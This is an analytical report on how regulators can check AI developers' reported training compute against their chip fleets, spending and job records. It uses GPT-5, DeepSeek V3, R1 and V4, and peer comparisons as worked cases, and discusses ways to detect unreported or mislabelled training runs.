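A reviewer can calculate the final run's shares of computing capacity and research spending from separate evidence, estimating capacity from power or chip counts and taking research spending from the accounts. If one share falls and the other doesn't, the cause is more likely to be a price or a fleet estimate than a missing run.

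A lower serving share leaves more capacity for other work. Anthropic's serving share fell from at most 44 percent in the first half of 2025 to at most 27 percent a year later, while its total compute bill nearly quadrupled. Its compute spending on everything except serving paying customers therefore rose about fivefold, from $1.3 billion to $6.6 billion. If its reported training compute did not grow by a similar amount, the reviewer would want to know what else the money bought.

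Comparing growth over time requires a consistent unit of capacity. OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that its capacity in H100-equivalents quadrupled each year, because newer chips do more work per watt. A reviewer who switched from power to H100-equivalents between two reports would introduce an artificial fall of about a quarter in the ratio of training compute to total capacity.

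A relative growth figure below 1 is also common. OpenAI's fleet grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. Over roughly the same period, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year, but they did not necessarily produce the best models.

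### GPT-5, a false alarm

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times the training compute of the one before. Epoch AI judged that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although the exact figures are uncertain. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

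Even if GPT-5's final run had cost as much as GPT-4.5's, its share of R&D compute would have been 44 percent lower. A reviewer who expected the old share to continue, and whose errors had a correlation of 0.9, would investigate any fall of more than about 34 percent. The result depends on how OpenAI accounts for research compute. If it spreads the cost over four years instead of the two that Epoch AI assumed, the 2024 cost is $7 billion and the minimum fall is 22 percent, which the reviewer would not investigate.

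Epoch AI attributes the smaller run to new techniques for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers used to use about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, but around September 2024 these techniques made extra post-training much more useful. Epoch AI estimates that they can match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a model that took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could be matched with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. The estimate rests on limited data, and the saving varies by benchmark.

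That explains why OpenAI could use less compute, but it could still have used its growing fleet to post-train a larger model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time and the compute for experiments. Post-training at that scale needs many tests and a lot of high-quality data, and each test takes more compute on a larger model. OpenAI was also under pressure to release soon, because Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding and people had expected a GPT-5 since late 2023. A smaller model is cheaper to serve to customers too, but Epoch AI is unsure how much that mattered, since OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a small one.

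Once experiments are included, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5. Compute had moved from the part of development that developers report to the part they don't, which can happen without a hidden training run.

Epoch AI's explanation comes from outside OpenAI, and it would fit a company hiding a training run equally well. But a reviewer can test its prediction that the savings would run out within about a year and that the next flagship would use more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If a credible figure showed that this model used less training compute than GPT-5 while OpenAI's fleet kept growing, the 2025 explanation would no longer be enough.

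### Other changes that move the ratios

Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can increase compute for reinforcement learning in post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, reinforcement learning that started at 1 percent of pre-training compute would equal it after eight months. Reinforcement learning takes more accelerator-hours per FLOP than pre-training, so the reviewer's conversion between FLOP and accelerator-hours becomes less accurate as reinforcement learning's share grows.

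If a new model takes a third of its predecessor's FLOP, and half of that is for reinforcement learning at a fifth of the normal utilisation, both models use the same number of accelerator-hours. A reviewer who applied one utilisation rate to both would wrongly conclude that the new model's final training used two-thirds fewer accelerator-hours.

Chips are also improving faster at agentic inference, in which a model works through many steps on its own, than in rated speed. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that worldwide capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity in rated 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. Measuring a fleet in H100-equivalents therefore understates the growth in how much reinforcement learning and serving it can do.

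**Coding agents.** OpenAI's researchers increasingly use AI agents that write code and run experiments, and this chip time would normally count as R&D in the company's accounts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, the prices outside customers pay, and that the 90th percentile was over $7,000. Willison (2026) read the median from OpenAI's chart as about $50 in April and $150 in June. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* gives a recent doubling time of roughly one month.

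OpenAI's two figures imply that its researchers use an average of at least $940 of compute each a day. At $2,000 a day, every thousand researchers would use about $500 million a year, or 1 percent of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. That is too little to explain a large fall in the final-run share. But five more monthly doublings would multiply internal use by 32, so unless growth slows soon, internal use will become one of the largest items in the budget.

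Agents may already be affecting the ratio indirectly. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level since the company began tracking it in January 2025, though OpenAI notes that its available compute had also grown.

*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts the growth in OpenAI's spending at threefold a year. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. At fourfold growth, a final run of constant size falls to a quarter of its previous share in one year, so Anthropic has to make its runs four times larger every year to keep the ratio level.

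Fast growth also increases the effect of timing errors. If a reviewer compares Anthropic's runs with spending from one quarter too late, the spending figure is 41 percent too high at fourfold annual growth. The error cancels out in comparisons between years as long as growth stays the same. If growth slowed to twofold, the error would shrink to 19 percent, and the final-run share would appear to rise by 19 percent with no change in training.

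Developers commit to capacity long before they decide how to use it. Anthropic usually books its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times, and about $70 billion of its commitments fall due in the next 12 months. It spent about $21.8 billion on compute in the 12 months to September 2026. The commitments include some costs other than compute, but a reviewer could use them to record an expected growth rate for the coming year before any results arrive.

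### Comparing developers with each other

Another developer's ratio gives the reviewer a benchmark that doesn't come from the company under review. But there are only about five developers at the largest scale and a few more with published accounts, so any average depends heavily on one or two companies.

Estimates of the final-run share of research exist for three companies. If peers are good predictors, the shares of any two should give a reasonable estimate of the third's. Each prediction in the table is the geometric mean of the other two companies' shares, using Denain and Wu's central estimates.

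| Developer | Final-run share of research | Predicted from the other two | Error in the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9.6% | 16.7% | 74% too high |
| MiniMax | 22.6% | 10.9% | 52% too low |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | 14.7% | 20% too high |

MiniMax and Z.ai are the closest pair in size and country, but they spent very different shares of their R&D compute on final runs. At MiniMax's share, Z.ai's $216 million of R&D compute would include $49 million of final runs, compared with an estimated $27 million. A reviewer who used MiniMax as the only peer would think Z.ai had left out almost half of its training, although the $27 million is an estimate for models that Z.ai released.

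Without its Hailuo video models, MiniMax's share is 12.2 percent and the mismatch nearly disappears. Excluding them is fair if the reviewer decides to do so before the comparison and also removes Hailuo's experiments from the total. The difference in serving share has no such simple fix, since MiniMax's share was about four times Z.ai's.

How far a developer trails the leaders could explain some of the variation. Denain and Wu reasoned that a company that can copy proven methods needs fewer experiments, so final runs should take a larger share of its research compute. MiniMax fits this, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. Z.ai doesn't fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that training on a stronger model's outputs might cut the compute a developer needs several-fold,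 but calls the evidence patchy. The chips that generate those outputs belong to the stronger model's developer, so that compute isn't counted in the copying developer's total.

Developers' businesses also differ. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies earn money from consumer apps, access to models, enterprise and government projects, licences, and indirectly through cloud services and advertising. Each source of income requires a different amount of compute for serving models.

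Accounting differences can make similar companies look different. Anthropic records its cloud partners' cut as a sales and marketing expense, while OpenAI may count Microsoft's cut as a cost of revenue, which would raise OpenAI's serving share for the same chip use. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI received 20 percent of Microsoft's revenue from the OpenAI models it hosted until April 2026, and now receives none. A reviewer who estimates serving compute from revenue would see a break in the estimates that month even if OpenAI's chip use stayed the same.

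Comparing a developer with its peers is more useful for judging changes in its ratios than their levels. A shift in technique, such as the move to post-training, affects most developers within months, so a reviewer in 2025 would have seen training compute grow slowly across the industry, and GPT-5 would have looked less unusual. A developer whose reported training compute stayed flat while its peers' rose with their computing capacity would deserve more attention.

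### Research on fraud at ordinary companies

*Using Nonfinancial Measures to Assess Fraud Risk* (Brazel, Jones and Zimbelman, 2009) tested whether physical quantities expose false financial figures. The study took companies that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had charged with reporting false revenue in their annual accounts and matched each with an honest competitor. For both, it compared revenue growth with growth in measures of size, such as headcount, floor space or number of shops, from the year before the fraud to its first year.

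The researchers had headcount data for 110 fraudulent companies, with frauds from 1994 to 2002, and 110 honest ones. According to *Failing The Sniff Test*, a release from Brazel's university, NC State, revenue growth differed from employee growth by about 4 percent at the honest companies and 20 percent at the fraudulent ones. For the other physical measures, the researchers had data on 50 companies of each kind. The gap between revenue and physical growth still separated the two groups after the researchers allowed for other known signs of fraud.

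Relative growth uses the same design, with chips in place of employees. The results do not carry over directly, because honest AI developers have much larger gaps between growth in chips and growth in training compute. OpenAI's fleet more than quadrupled in a year in which its flagship's training compute probably fell. The study also compared averages for two groups of equal size, and even a clear difference in averages can lead to many false alarms when dishonest companies are rare. It measured growth from the year before a fraud to the fraud's first year, and a trend in compute would also show an omission in the year it began.

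Brazel, Jones and Lian later surveyed 30 auditors, then tested the auditors' benchmarks on 429 fraud cases from 1994 to 2014 and on companies with no known fraud. NC State's *Study IDs Best ‘Red Flags’ Auditors Can Use to Spot Financial Fraud* reports that the auditors mostly compared a company's figures with the previous year's or with other figures in its own accounts. Neither comparison worked well, and in some periods neither worked at all. Industry data, physical measures and cash flows all did better, and the best indicator was the difference between a company's revenue growth and its industry's.

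This is a reason to compare a reported FLOP total with the developer's fleet as well as with last year's total, and to compare the total's growth with growth at other developers. The peer comparison will be weaker here than in the study, because an average over five AI developers is much less steady than an industry average over thousands of listed companies.

Auditors can also overlook an inconsistency in front of them. *Auditors' Reactions to Inconsistencies between Financial and Nonfinancial Measures* (Brazel, Jones and Prawitt, 2014) describes an experiment in which a high risk of fraud alone did not make auditors give more weight to physical measures that conflicted with the accounts. Auditors did react when a prompt pointed them to the conflict, and they reacted more strongly to the prompt when the risk was high. A regulator could build the prompt into its reporting form by having the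 form calculate the four ratios and show last year's values beside them.

### How often developers should report

The experiments with planted errors give little direct guidance on which time interval to use. Kinney used monthly figures and Loebbecke and Steinbart used annual ones, but their companies, errors and rules also differed, so the results can't show whether monthly data works better. Brazel, Jones and Zimbelman excluded frauds that involved quarterly data.

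Shorter intervals make a training run easier to see, until the interval is as short as the run. The run of 10^26 FLOP that takes 1 percent of OpenAI's hours for a year would take about 4 percent of the hours in an average quarter if it lasted three months. It would also take about 4 percent of the hours in an average month, so monthly data would not make it easier to see, but would show when it started and stopped. Prices, chip types and accounting rules also change less between two quarters than between two years, so more of the reviewer's errors cancel.

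Monthly totals alone would miss most changes in use, because a developer that starts a large run takes the chips from other work. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI restricted research on Astra, its most capable model, for security reasons. OpenAI reported that over the following week, in the workloads it analysed, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the loss. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2 percent, so an outsider would need chip-hours for each class of model to see the shift.

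Frequent tests also produce more false alarms. If each test has a 5 percent chance of wrongly flagging an honest developer and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 19 percent with quarterly tests and 46 percent with monthly ones. To keep the yearly risk at 5 percent, the reviewer would have to lower the false alarm rate to 1.3 percent per quarterly test or 0.4 percent per monthly test, which gives up some of the sensitivity gained by testing more often.

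Monthly ratios would also vary widely at an honest developer, since one that does a single large run a year has a final-run share of zero in most months. Developers should probably record hours by month, split into final runs, experiments, internal use and serving, and submit them every quarter. The reviewer can then calculate the four ratios over the latest 12 months and use the monthly figures to find when a change began.

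## Finding out what a residual is

One version of the invented developer's balance left 35 million accelerator-hours unexplained, although its two reported final runs took only 7 million and 3 million. Unreported runs are a poor explanation for a residual this large, because the developer would have had to hide five runs as big as its largest reported one, or a single run five times as big.

The reviewer's own estimates could also be wrong, so the reviewer should first recheck the fleet size, the chip price and the dates of the runs. If the gap remains, they should then list what could account for the unexplained hours and find out which records would distinguish between these causes.

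### What could have used the hours

The table gives eight causes, with sizes for a developer of this scale.

| Cause | Possible size (million hours) | Pattern over time | Record that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model trained but never released | 3 to 7 for each model like the reported ones | A steady block of weeks or months, with no release afterwards | Job records and saved copies of the model |
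| An abandoned run | Up to 7 | A block that stops abruptly | Job records and the date of the last saved copy |
| Reserved chips not yet in use | Up to 13 | Jumps at each delivery, then shrinks | Supplier invoices set against power logs |
| Synthetic data | 0.2 to 5 | Bursts before and during training | Job records and the stored data |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.4 to 15 | The weeks before a release, and again after it | Job records for each training stage |
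| Staff using the developer's own models | Up to 8 | Rises from month to month | Usage logs for internal accounts |
| Capacity rented to others | Whatever the contract gives | A step on the handover date | The contract and the customer's payments |
| Training left out of the report | 3 to 7 for each run like the reported ones | Same as for an unreleased model | Job records compared with the report |

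The 13 million hours for idle chips assume that the developer added 6,000 chips during the year and that each waited three months for installation. For staff use, the table assumes 100 researchers who each use $600 of inference a day on 250 days a year, at $2 per chip-hour. The $600 is the median that OpenAI reported for its own researchers. The staff-use figure is probably too high, because the $600 is at API prices.

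The ranges for synthetic data and reinforcement learning are wide because real cases differ so much. Training DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 added only about 5 percent to the hours spent on its base model, V3, while Reflection's reinforcement learning for Beam took more than twice as many hours as its pre-training.

The reviewer's estimate for experiments already includes a normal amount of most of these things, so they add to the residual only where the developer did more than that. No single cause has to account for all 35 million hours. Idle chips and heavy reinforcement learning could together account for 28 million, and the remaining 7 million would be under the threshold.

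Unreleased models can include ones that a developer trains for a few customers and never announces. Denain and Wu left such models out of their estimates of final training runs. They doubt that this matters much, because companies probably built them by adding a little training to models they had already released. Developers also train some models only to help build others. For V4, which came out in 2026, DeepSeek trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, then trained the one model that users see to imitate them all.

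In the logs, a training run for an unreleased model looks the same as a run that the developer should have reported, because both are long jobs on many chips that produce a finished model. A reviewer who finds such a job still has to work out whether the rules required the developer to report it.

### The records and who writes them

The supplier's invoices show how many hours the developer paid for, but not how it used them. Power logs from the data centre's operator or the electricity company show whether the chips were busy, but a reviewer can't tell from them which model was running.

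An allocation ledger is the developer's internal account of which team or project had which chips. Job records are more detailed. The software that schedules work on a cluster automatically logs when each job started and ended, how many chips it had and who launched it. Job records are the most useful of the four for this purpose, but they and the ledger are also the least independent, because the developer's own staff administer the system and choose the job names.

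A reviewer can find unlisted jobs by starting from the chips' power logs and then checking the job records. Starting from the list of jobs can only confirm that the listed jobs took place. If the power logs show that a hall of 1,000 chips was busy throughout a week in March, the job records should contain 168,000 chip-hours for that hall and week. If they contain 60,000, someone used the other 108,000 without leaving a record, or somebody removed the record.

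To explain the 35 million hours, the reviewer would start with the evidence that is easiest to get. Invoices and power logs would show how much of the gap was idle chips, and a contract would show how much the developer rented out. Both kinds of evidence come partly from other companies. The reviewer would need the job records only for the hours still unexplained.

### Checking a manager's explanation

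Auditors have to check management's explanation of a difference against separate evidence. People are tempted to skip this step because a fluent explanation from someone who knows the business tends to sound right.

Suppose the developer's head of computing tells the reviewer that a training run failed in May and used 20 million hours. The reviewer has to check how many hours the run used as well as whether it failed. If the job records for the run add up to only 12 million hours, the residual falls by 12 million to 23 million. That is still above the threshold of 15 million, so the reviewer should keep asking about the rest.

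The evidence must also fit the explanation better than it fits the alternatives. An invoice for May proves that the developer had the chips that month, but that would also be true if the run had succeeded and the developer had not reported it. The copies of the model that training software saves at intervals, so that a run can resume after a fault, are a better test. If no later job loaded the last copy, the developer probably abandoned the run. If a job in June loaded it and continued training, the run did not fail in May.

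A confirming email from another manager in the same department adds little, because it comes from the same source as the explanation. A supplier's fault report for the failed hardware would be stronger evidence. The reviewer should also ask whether anything in May made the gap larger, such as renting extra chips to replace the broken ones.

When management can't explain a difference, or the evidence doesn't support its explanation, auditing standards require the auditor to test the figure in other ways. An unexplained difference raises the auditor's estimate of the risk that the figure is wrong, but the auditor still has to establish whether it is.

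### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million

The best-known argument about a training figure and a fleet concerned V3. DeepSeek released it in December 2024, and a month later its low cost was news around the world. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the hours by stage, with a cost that assumes a rental price of $2 per H800-hour:

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
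| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

These hours are consistent with the size of the model and its training data. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Over 2.664 million GPU-hours, that amount of computation works out to 35 percent of an H800's 16-bit peak, the same utilisation that Meta's figures imply for its largest Llama 3 model. On the paper's cluster of 2,048 H800s, pre-training would have taken 54 days, which is consistent with the paper's "less than two months".

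The paper's warning that the $5.576 million excludes earlier research and test runs got lost as people repeated the number.

In *DeepSeek Debates*, published by SemiAnalysis at the end of January, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) criticized the "$6 million" headline figure. They believed DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, including roughly 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. Many of the others were H20s, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and some of those were still on order. *DeepSeek Debates* estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion and that operating them cost $944 million. It compared the headline figure to quoting the price of one component as the price of the whole product.

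Most of the gap between $5.6 million and $2.5 billion exists because the two figures measure different things. The table adjusts for these differences one at a time, assuming that the servers last four years and that the operating cost covers the same period.

| Comparison | Cost of the fleet | Cost of V3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As people quoted them | $2.54 billion, to buy and operate | $5.6 million, one run | 456 to 1 |
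| One year of the fleet | $636 million | $5.6 million | 114 to 1 |
| With experiments added to V3 | $636 million | $19 million to $112 million | 6 to 34 to 1 |

The last row assumes that final runs take 5 to 30 percent of research compute, the full range suggested earlier for commercial developers. Comparing the two figures over the same period and for the same activities therefore shrinks the gap to between a thirteenth and an eightieth of its original size, which can happen even if both original figures are correct.

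A factor of at least 6 is still large, and Patel and colleagues give several reasons for it. DeepSeek shares the chips with High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that set it up, and the two companies use them for trading and serving customers as well as for training and research. DeepSeek also built other models on the same fleet, including V2, released in May 2024. Chips still on order did no work. How much of the gap each of these accounts for is unknown, so a reviewer can't say whether together they explain all of it.

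The size of the fleet also remained in dispute, as did everything calculated from it. The 50,000 figure is SemiAnalysis's estimate, based on its own model of chip sales. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports that American officials had suspected DeepSeek of holding H100s that export rules barred it from buying, while Nvidia said the H800s had arrived before the restrictions took effect. The same article puts outside estimates of V3's real cost at tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. The table's range of $19 million to $112 million falls in the lower part of those estimates.

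Nobody disputed the 2.788 million hours with evidence, and an outsider could hardly have done so, because only job records or power logs from the cluster could confirm the count. The $5.576 million is that count multiplied by an assumed price. DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, so there is no rental invoice to check it against.

### What DeepSeek published about R1 and V4

DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025 without a compute figure. Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek left it out deliberately, because the figure would have revealed that the company had more chips than its public account implied.

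The figure appeared that September in the supplement to the Nature paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* notes that it was the company's first estimate of R1's training cost. The total is 147,000 H800-hours, or $294,000 at the same $2 an hour:

- 101,000 hours for R1-Zero, an earlier version trained by reinforcement learning alone
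- 5,000 hours for creating fine-tuning data
- 41,000 hours for R1 itself

The work ran on 512 H800s for a little under 12 days in total. This doesn't support the suspicion of a larger fleet, since 512 chips is a quarter of the cluster DeepSeek had already described for V3. But the figure covers only the successful runs. The supplement also mentions preparatory experiments with a smaller model on A100s, an older chip, and the cost table doesn't include them.

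Even from one short table, a reviewer could put R1's final run at either 41,000 or 147,000 hours, depending on whether R1-Zero counts as part of R1's training or as an earlier experiment. There is a good case for counting it, because DeepSeek trained other models on reasoning that R1-Zero had produced.

The V3 report contains a small residual of its own. It says that DeepSeek distilled reasoning ability into V3 from a model in the R1 series, so DeepSeek had already trained an R1 model by December 2024, when it had published no compute figures for any model in that series. The 5,000 hours of post-training in V3's table cannot include that model's training. The European Commission's guidelines would have allowed DeepSeek to leave it out of V3's total, because they exclude the training of a parent model for distillation.

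For V4, a reviewer can work from the size of the models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two of them. V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token and trained on 33 trillion tokens, and V4-Flash uses 13 billion and trained on 32 trillion. The usual formula gives these figures for pre-training:

| Model | FLOP | H800-hours at V3's efficiency | Cost at $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.7 million | $5.3 million |
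| V4-Flash | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.0 million | $4.0 million |
| V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 | 7.9 million | $15.7 million |

The hours are rough, because DeepSeek may have used other chips. V4's training also had to go back to an earlier saved copy, which V3's never did, and the discarded steps took chip time without adding to the token count. A technique that DeepSeek switched on after such faults made training about 20 percent slower while it was in use, though the paper calls the overall slowdown negligible.

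The estimate of 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for V4-Pro is 3 percent below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. It leaves out attention and all of post-training, so the full total could well be above the threshold. Much of the post-training went into the specialist models that V4 learned to imitate, though, and a developer could argue that these are parent models whose training doesn't count. An outside estimate can't settle a question this close, but it can give the regulator a reason to ask it.

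### When the reported runs are too big for the fleet

A residual is negative when the reported training and the normal allowances add up to more hours than the developer had. In the mild case, the reported runs fit within the capacity and only the allowances are too large. For example, a small developer that put half its chips into one big run and did little other research that year would have a negative residual even if its report were accurate. In the severe case, the reported runs alone exceed the capacity, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.

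V4 is an example of this. Suppose a reviewer assumed that DeepSeek owned only the 2,048 H800s in the V3 report, which can supply 17.9 million GPU-hours in a year. Pre-training the two V4 models would take 9.9 million GPU-hours at V3's efficiency. At 15 percent utilisation, the low end of Denain and Wu's range, it would take 22.8 million, more than the fleet could supply in a year. The mistake is the assumed fleet size, because the V3 report described the cluster for one run in 2024 and gives no reason to think that those were DeepSeek's only chips or that it bought none later.

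Most negative residuals probably come from errors in the reviewer's estimate or from differences in what the developer counted. The reviewer may have missed short-term rentals or chips belonging to a parent company, put a run in the wrong year, or counted a shared base model once for each version built on it. A developer that started from another company's open model may have included that company's training in its own total, as the EU rules require. A reviewer who assumes too low a utilisation rate will also overestimate the hours a run took.

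A developer might also overstate its training, perhaps to impress investors, or hold undeclared chips, which export controls give Chinese companies a motive to do. A developer that reported its training truthfully but left some of its chips undeclared would have a negative residual, so negative residuals can be useful to an export-control agency even if a safety regulator has little interest in them.

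A negative residual doesn't show that the report is complete. If the reviewer underestimates capacity by 20 million hours and the developer has left out 15 million hours of training, the residual will be −5 million hours. The reviewer should correct the capacity estimate and do the subtraction again.

### A training run with the wrong label

So far, this report has considered developers that hide a training run by leaving it out of their records. A developer can more easily hide a run by recording it as something else.

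In the simpler version of the example, the invented developer has 100 million hours available. It leaves its 7-million-hour run out of the report and records it in its own ledger as experiments.

| Line (million hours) | Complete report | Run left out, seen by an outsider | Run left out, seen by an auditor with the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported final runs | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Experiments | 40 | 40 | 47 |
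| Inference | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Lost time | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Capacity rented out | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Residual | 5 | 12 | 5 |

The outsider uses an independent estimate of 40 million chip-hours for experiments, so the missing run raises the residual to 12 million, which is still under the threshold. The auditor does worse despite having better information. The ledger includes every chip-hour and lists 47 million under experiments, which is within the expected range of 30 to 50 million, so the residual is the same as if the developer had been honest. The detection limit of 0.6 × 10^26 FLOP for an auditor with records of every job has the same weakness, because it applies only to hours missing from the records, not to hours recorded under the wrong heading.

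This works because experiments use so much of a developer's compute. At a developer like OpenAI, a run of 10^26 FLOP counted as experiments would raise their share of all chip-hours from, say, 59 to 60 percent.

Experiments are also the least described part of the work. *DeepLoop* (2026), an academic paper on a small language model design, gives an unusually detailed account of its computing. It says its 16 reported training runs took about 3,700 GPU-hours, and the hours it lists for each run add up to 3,734. Unreported exploratory work took about 7,000 more, or 65 percent of the project, and the paper covers it in one sentence with no breakdown. Nothing suggests that this figure is wrong. But if a paper this detailed gives only a single round number for its experiments, a reviewer should expect no more from a company that runs thousands of them.

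Inference is a less attractive place to hide a training run, because booking the run there would lower the company's gross margin. Reinforcement learning is the exception. Most of the chips it uses are generating text, so the jobs look like inference to anyone who doesn't know what the text is for.

### Ways to catch a mislabelled run

A regulator could make developers report experiments in finer categories, such as small tests, large trial runs, synthetic data, and models trained but not released. If the invented developer's 40 million hours were split evenly among four categories, the hidden run would raise one of them by 70 percent, compared with about 18 percent if all experiments were reported together. But a developer could spread the run over all four and raise each by only about 18 percent. Some work also doesn't fit neatly into one category. R1-Zero was both an experiment and a source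 of training data for other models, so DeepSeek could have reported its 101,000 hours under either category in good faith.

The main gain from a line that asks for finished models is legal. A manager who calls a finished model "experiments" can claim to have misunderstood the word, but would find it much harder to explain leaving the model off that line.

The developer's experiments normally use about 3.3 million hours a month. If the hidden run lasted two months and came on top of this work, the monthly total would roughly double to 6.8 million in both months, and a reviewer would immediately notice the increase. But if the developer paused its ordinary experiments to make room, the total would hardly change, because the hidden run would replace other hours under the same heading.

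**Minimum job sizes.** The most promising reply is to require the developer to list every job above a certain size, whatever it calls the job. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 8 million H100-hours at 35 percent utilisation, so OpenAI could have run fewer than 1,000 jobs of that size with its 7.9 billion H100-hours in 2025, even if it had done nothing else, and an auditor could look at each one.

A rule that lists jobs above a minimum size can miss a large training run if each restart counts as a new job. Beam restarted 103 times in 21.9 days of pre-training, so each stretch lasted about five hours on average and used roughly 31,000 chip-hours. A rule that listed jobs above 100,000 chip-hours could therefore miss Beam's entire run of 3.2 million chip-hours, even if the developer reported honestly. The rule has to join jobs that load one another's saved copies and apply the minimum size to their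 combined total. It also has to include the chips that generate text for reinforcement learning, which may run as separate jobs.

A developer could still hide the connection between two jobs by copying a saved model by hand or deleting the record that links them. The auditor would then look for long jobs that start from a trained model with no recorded origin.

**Size and performance.** A released model's size gives a rough idea of its training compute. V3 passes this test, as shown above. Anyone who downloads an open model can count its parameters, but they have to rely on the developer for the number of training tokens. If DeepSeek had used twice as many tokens and twice as many hours to train V3 as it reported, the calculated utilisation would still be 35 percent.

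Estimating a model's training compute from its performance relies less on what the developer says, but it is much less precise. Patel and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for the same capability fourfold each year, and they cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a tenfold figure. After two years, the compute estimates implied by these rates for a given score differ by a factor of about six. On DeepSeek's own tests, V4-Flash beat the earlier V3.2 base model on most benchmarks with about a third of the active parameters, and its estimated pre-training compute is a quarter below V3's. A reviewer who inferred V4-Flash's compute from its scores would probably have guessed too high and suspected that an honest report was too low.

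Comparing a model's scores with its reported compute could still expose a very large understatement, perhaps tenfold or more. This doesn't work for a run whose model never leaves the company, because nobody outside can test that model or count its parameters. For such a run, a list of the largest chains of jobs is the only one of these replies likely to work, and it requires access that only the developer or an authority such as the AI Office can give.

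### What the reviewer can ask for

A residual above the threshold justifies a letter to the developer. The letter should give the reviewer's figures, so that the developer can correct them, and ask for specific records. For the invented developer, it might read: "We estimate that you had 130 million accelerator-hours in 2026, and that reported runs, normal research, customers and lost time account for 95 million of them. Please account for the other 35 million by month, and send invoices, any contracts for renting out capacity, and a list of your 50 largest chains of training jobs."

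If the developer's reply brings the residual below the threshold, the reviewer can stop. If part of the gap remains, or the developer refuses to send the records, the reviewer has reason to use any stronger powers it has, such as auditing the job records or visiting the data centre. A remaining gap or a refusal does not prove that the report was false, since the developer may have poor records or a contract that forbids sharing them.

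To conclude that a developer reported falsely, the reviewer needs to find the run in the records as a job or chain of jobs, estimate its FLOP, identify a rule that required the developer to count or report it, and show that the report leaves it out. Whether the developer did so on purpose is a separate question that depends on who chose the run's label and what they knew.

The V3 case shows why the bar should be this high. The fleet cost 456 times the reported cost of the run, but the paper accurately described what its figure covered, and nobody has identified a run that DeepSeek was obliged to include and left out. A regulator who had announced a finding based on that ratio would have been faulting DeepSeek for a claim it never made.
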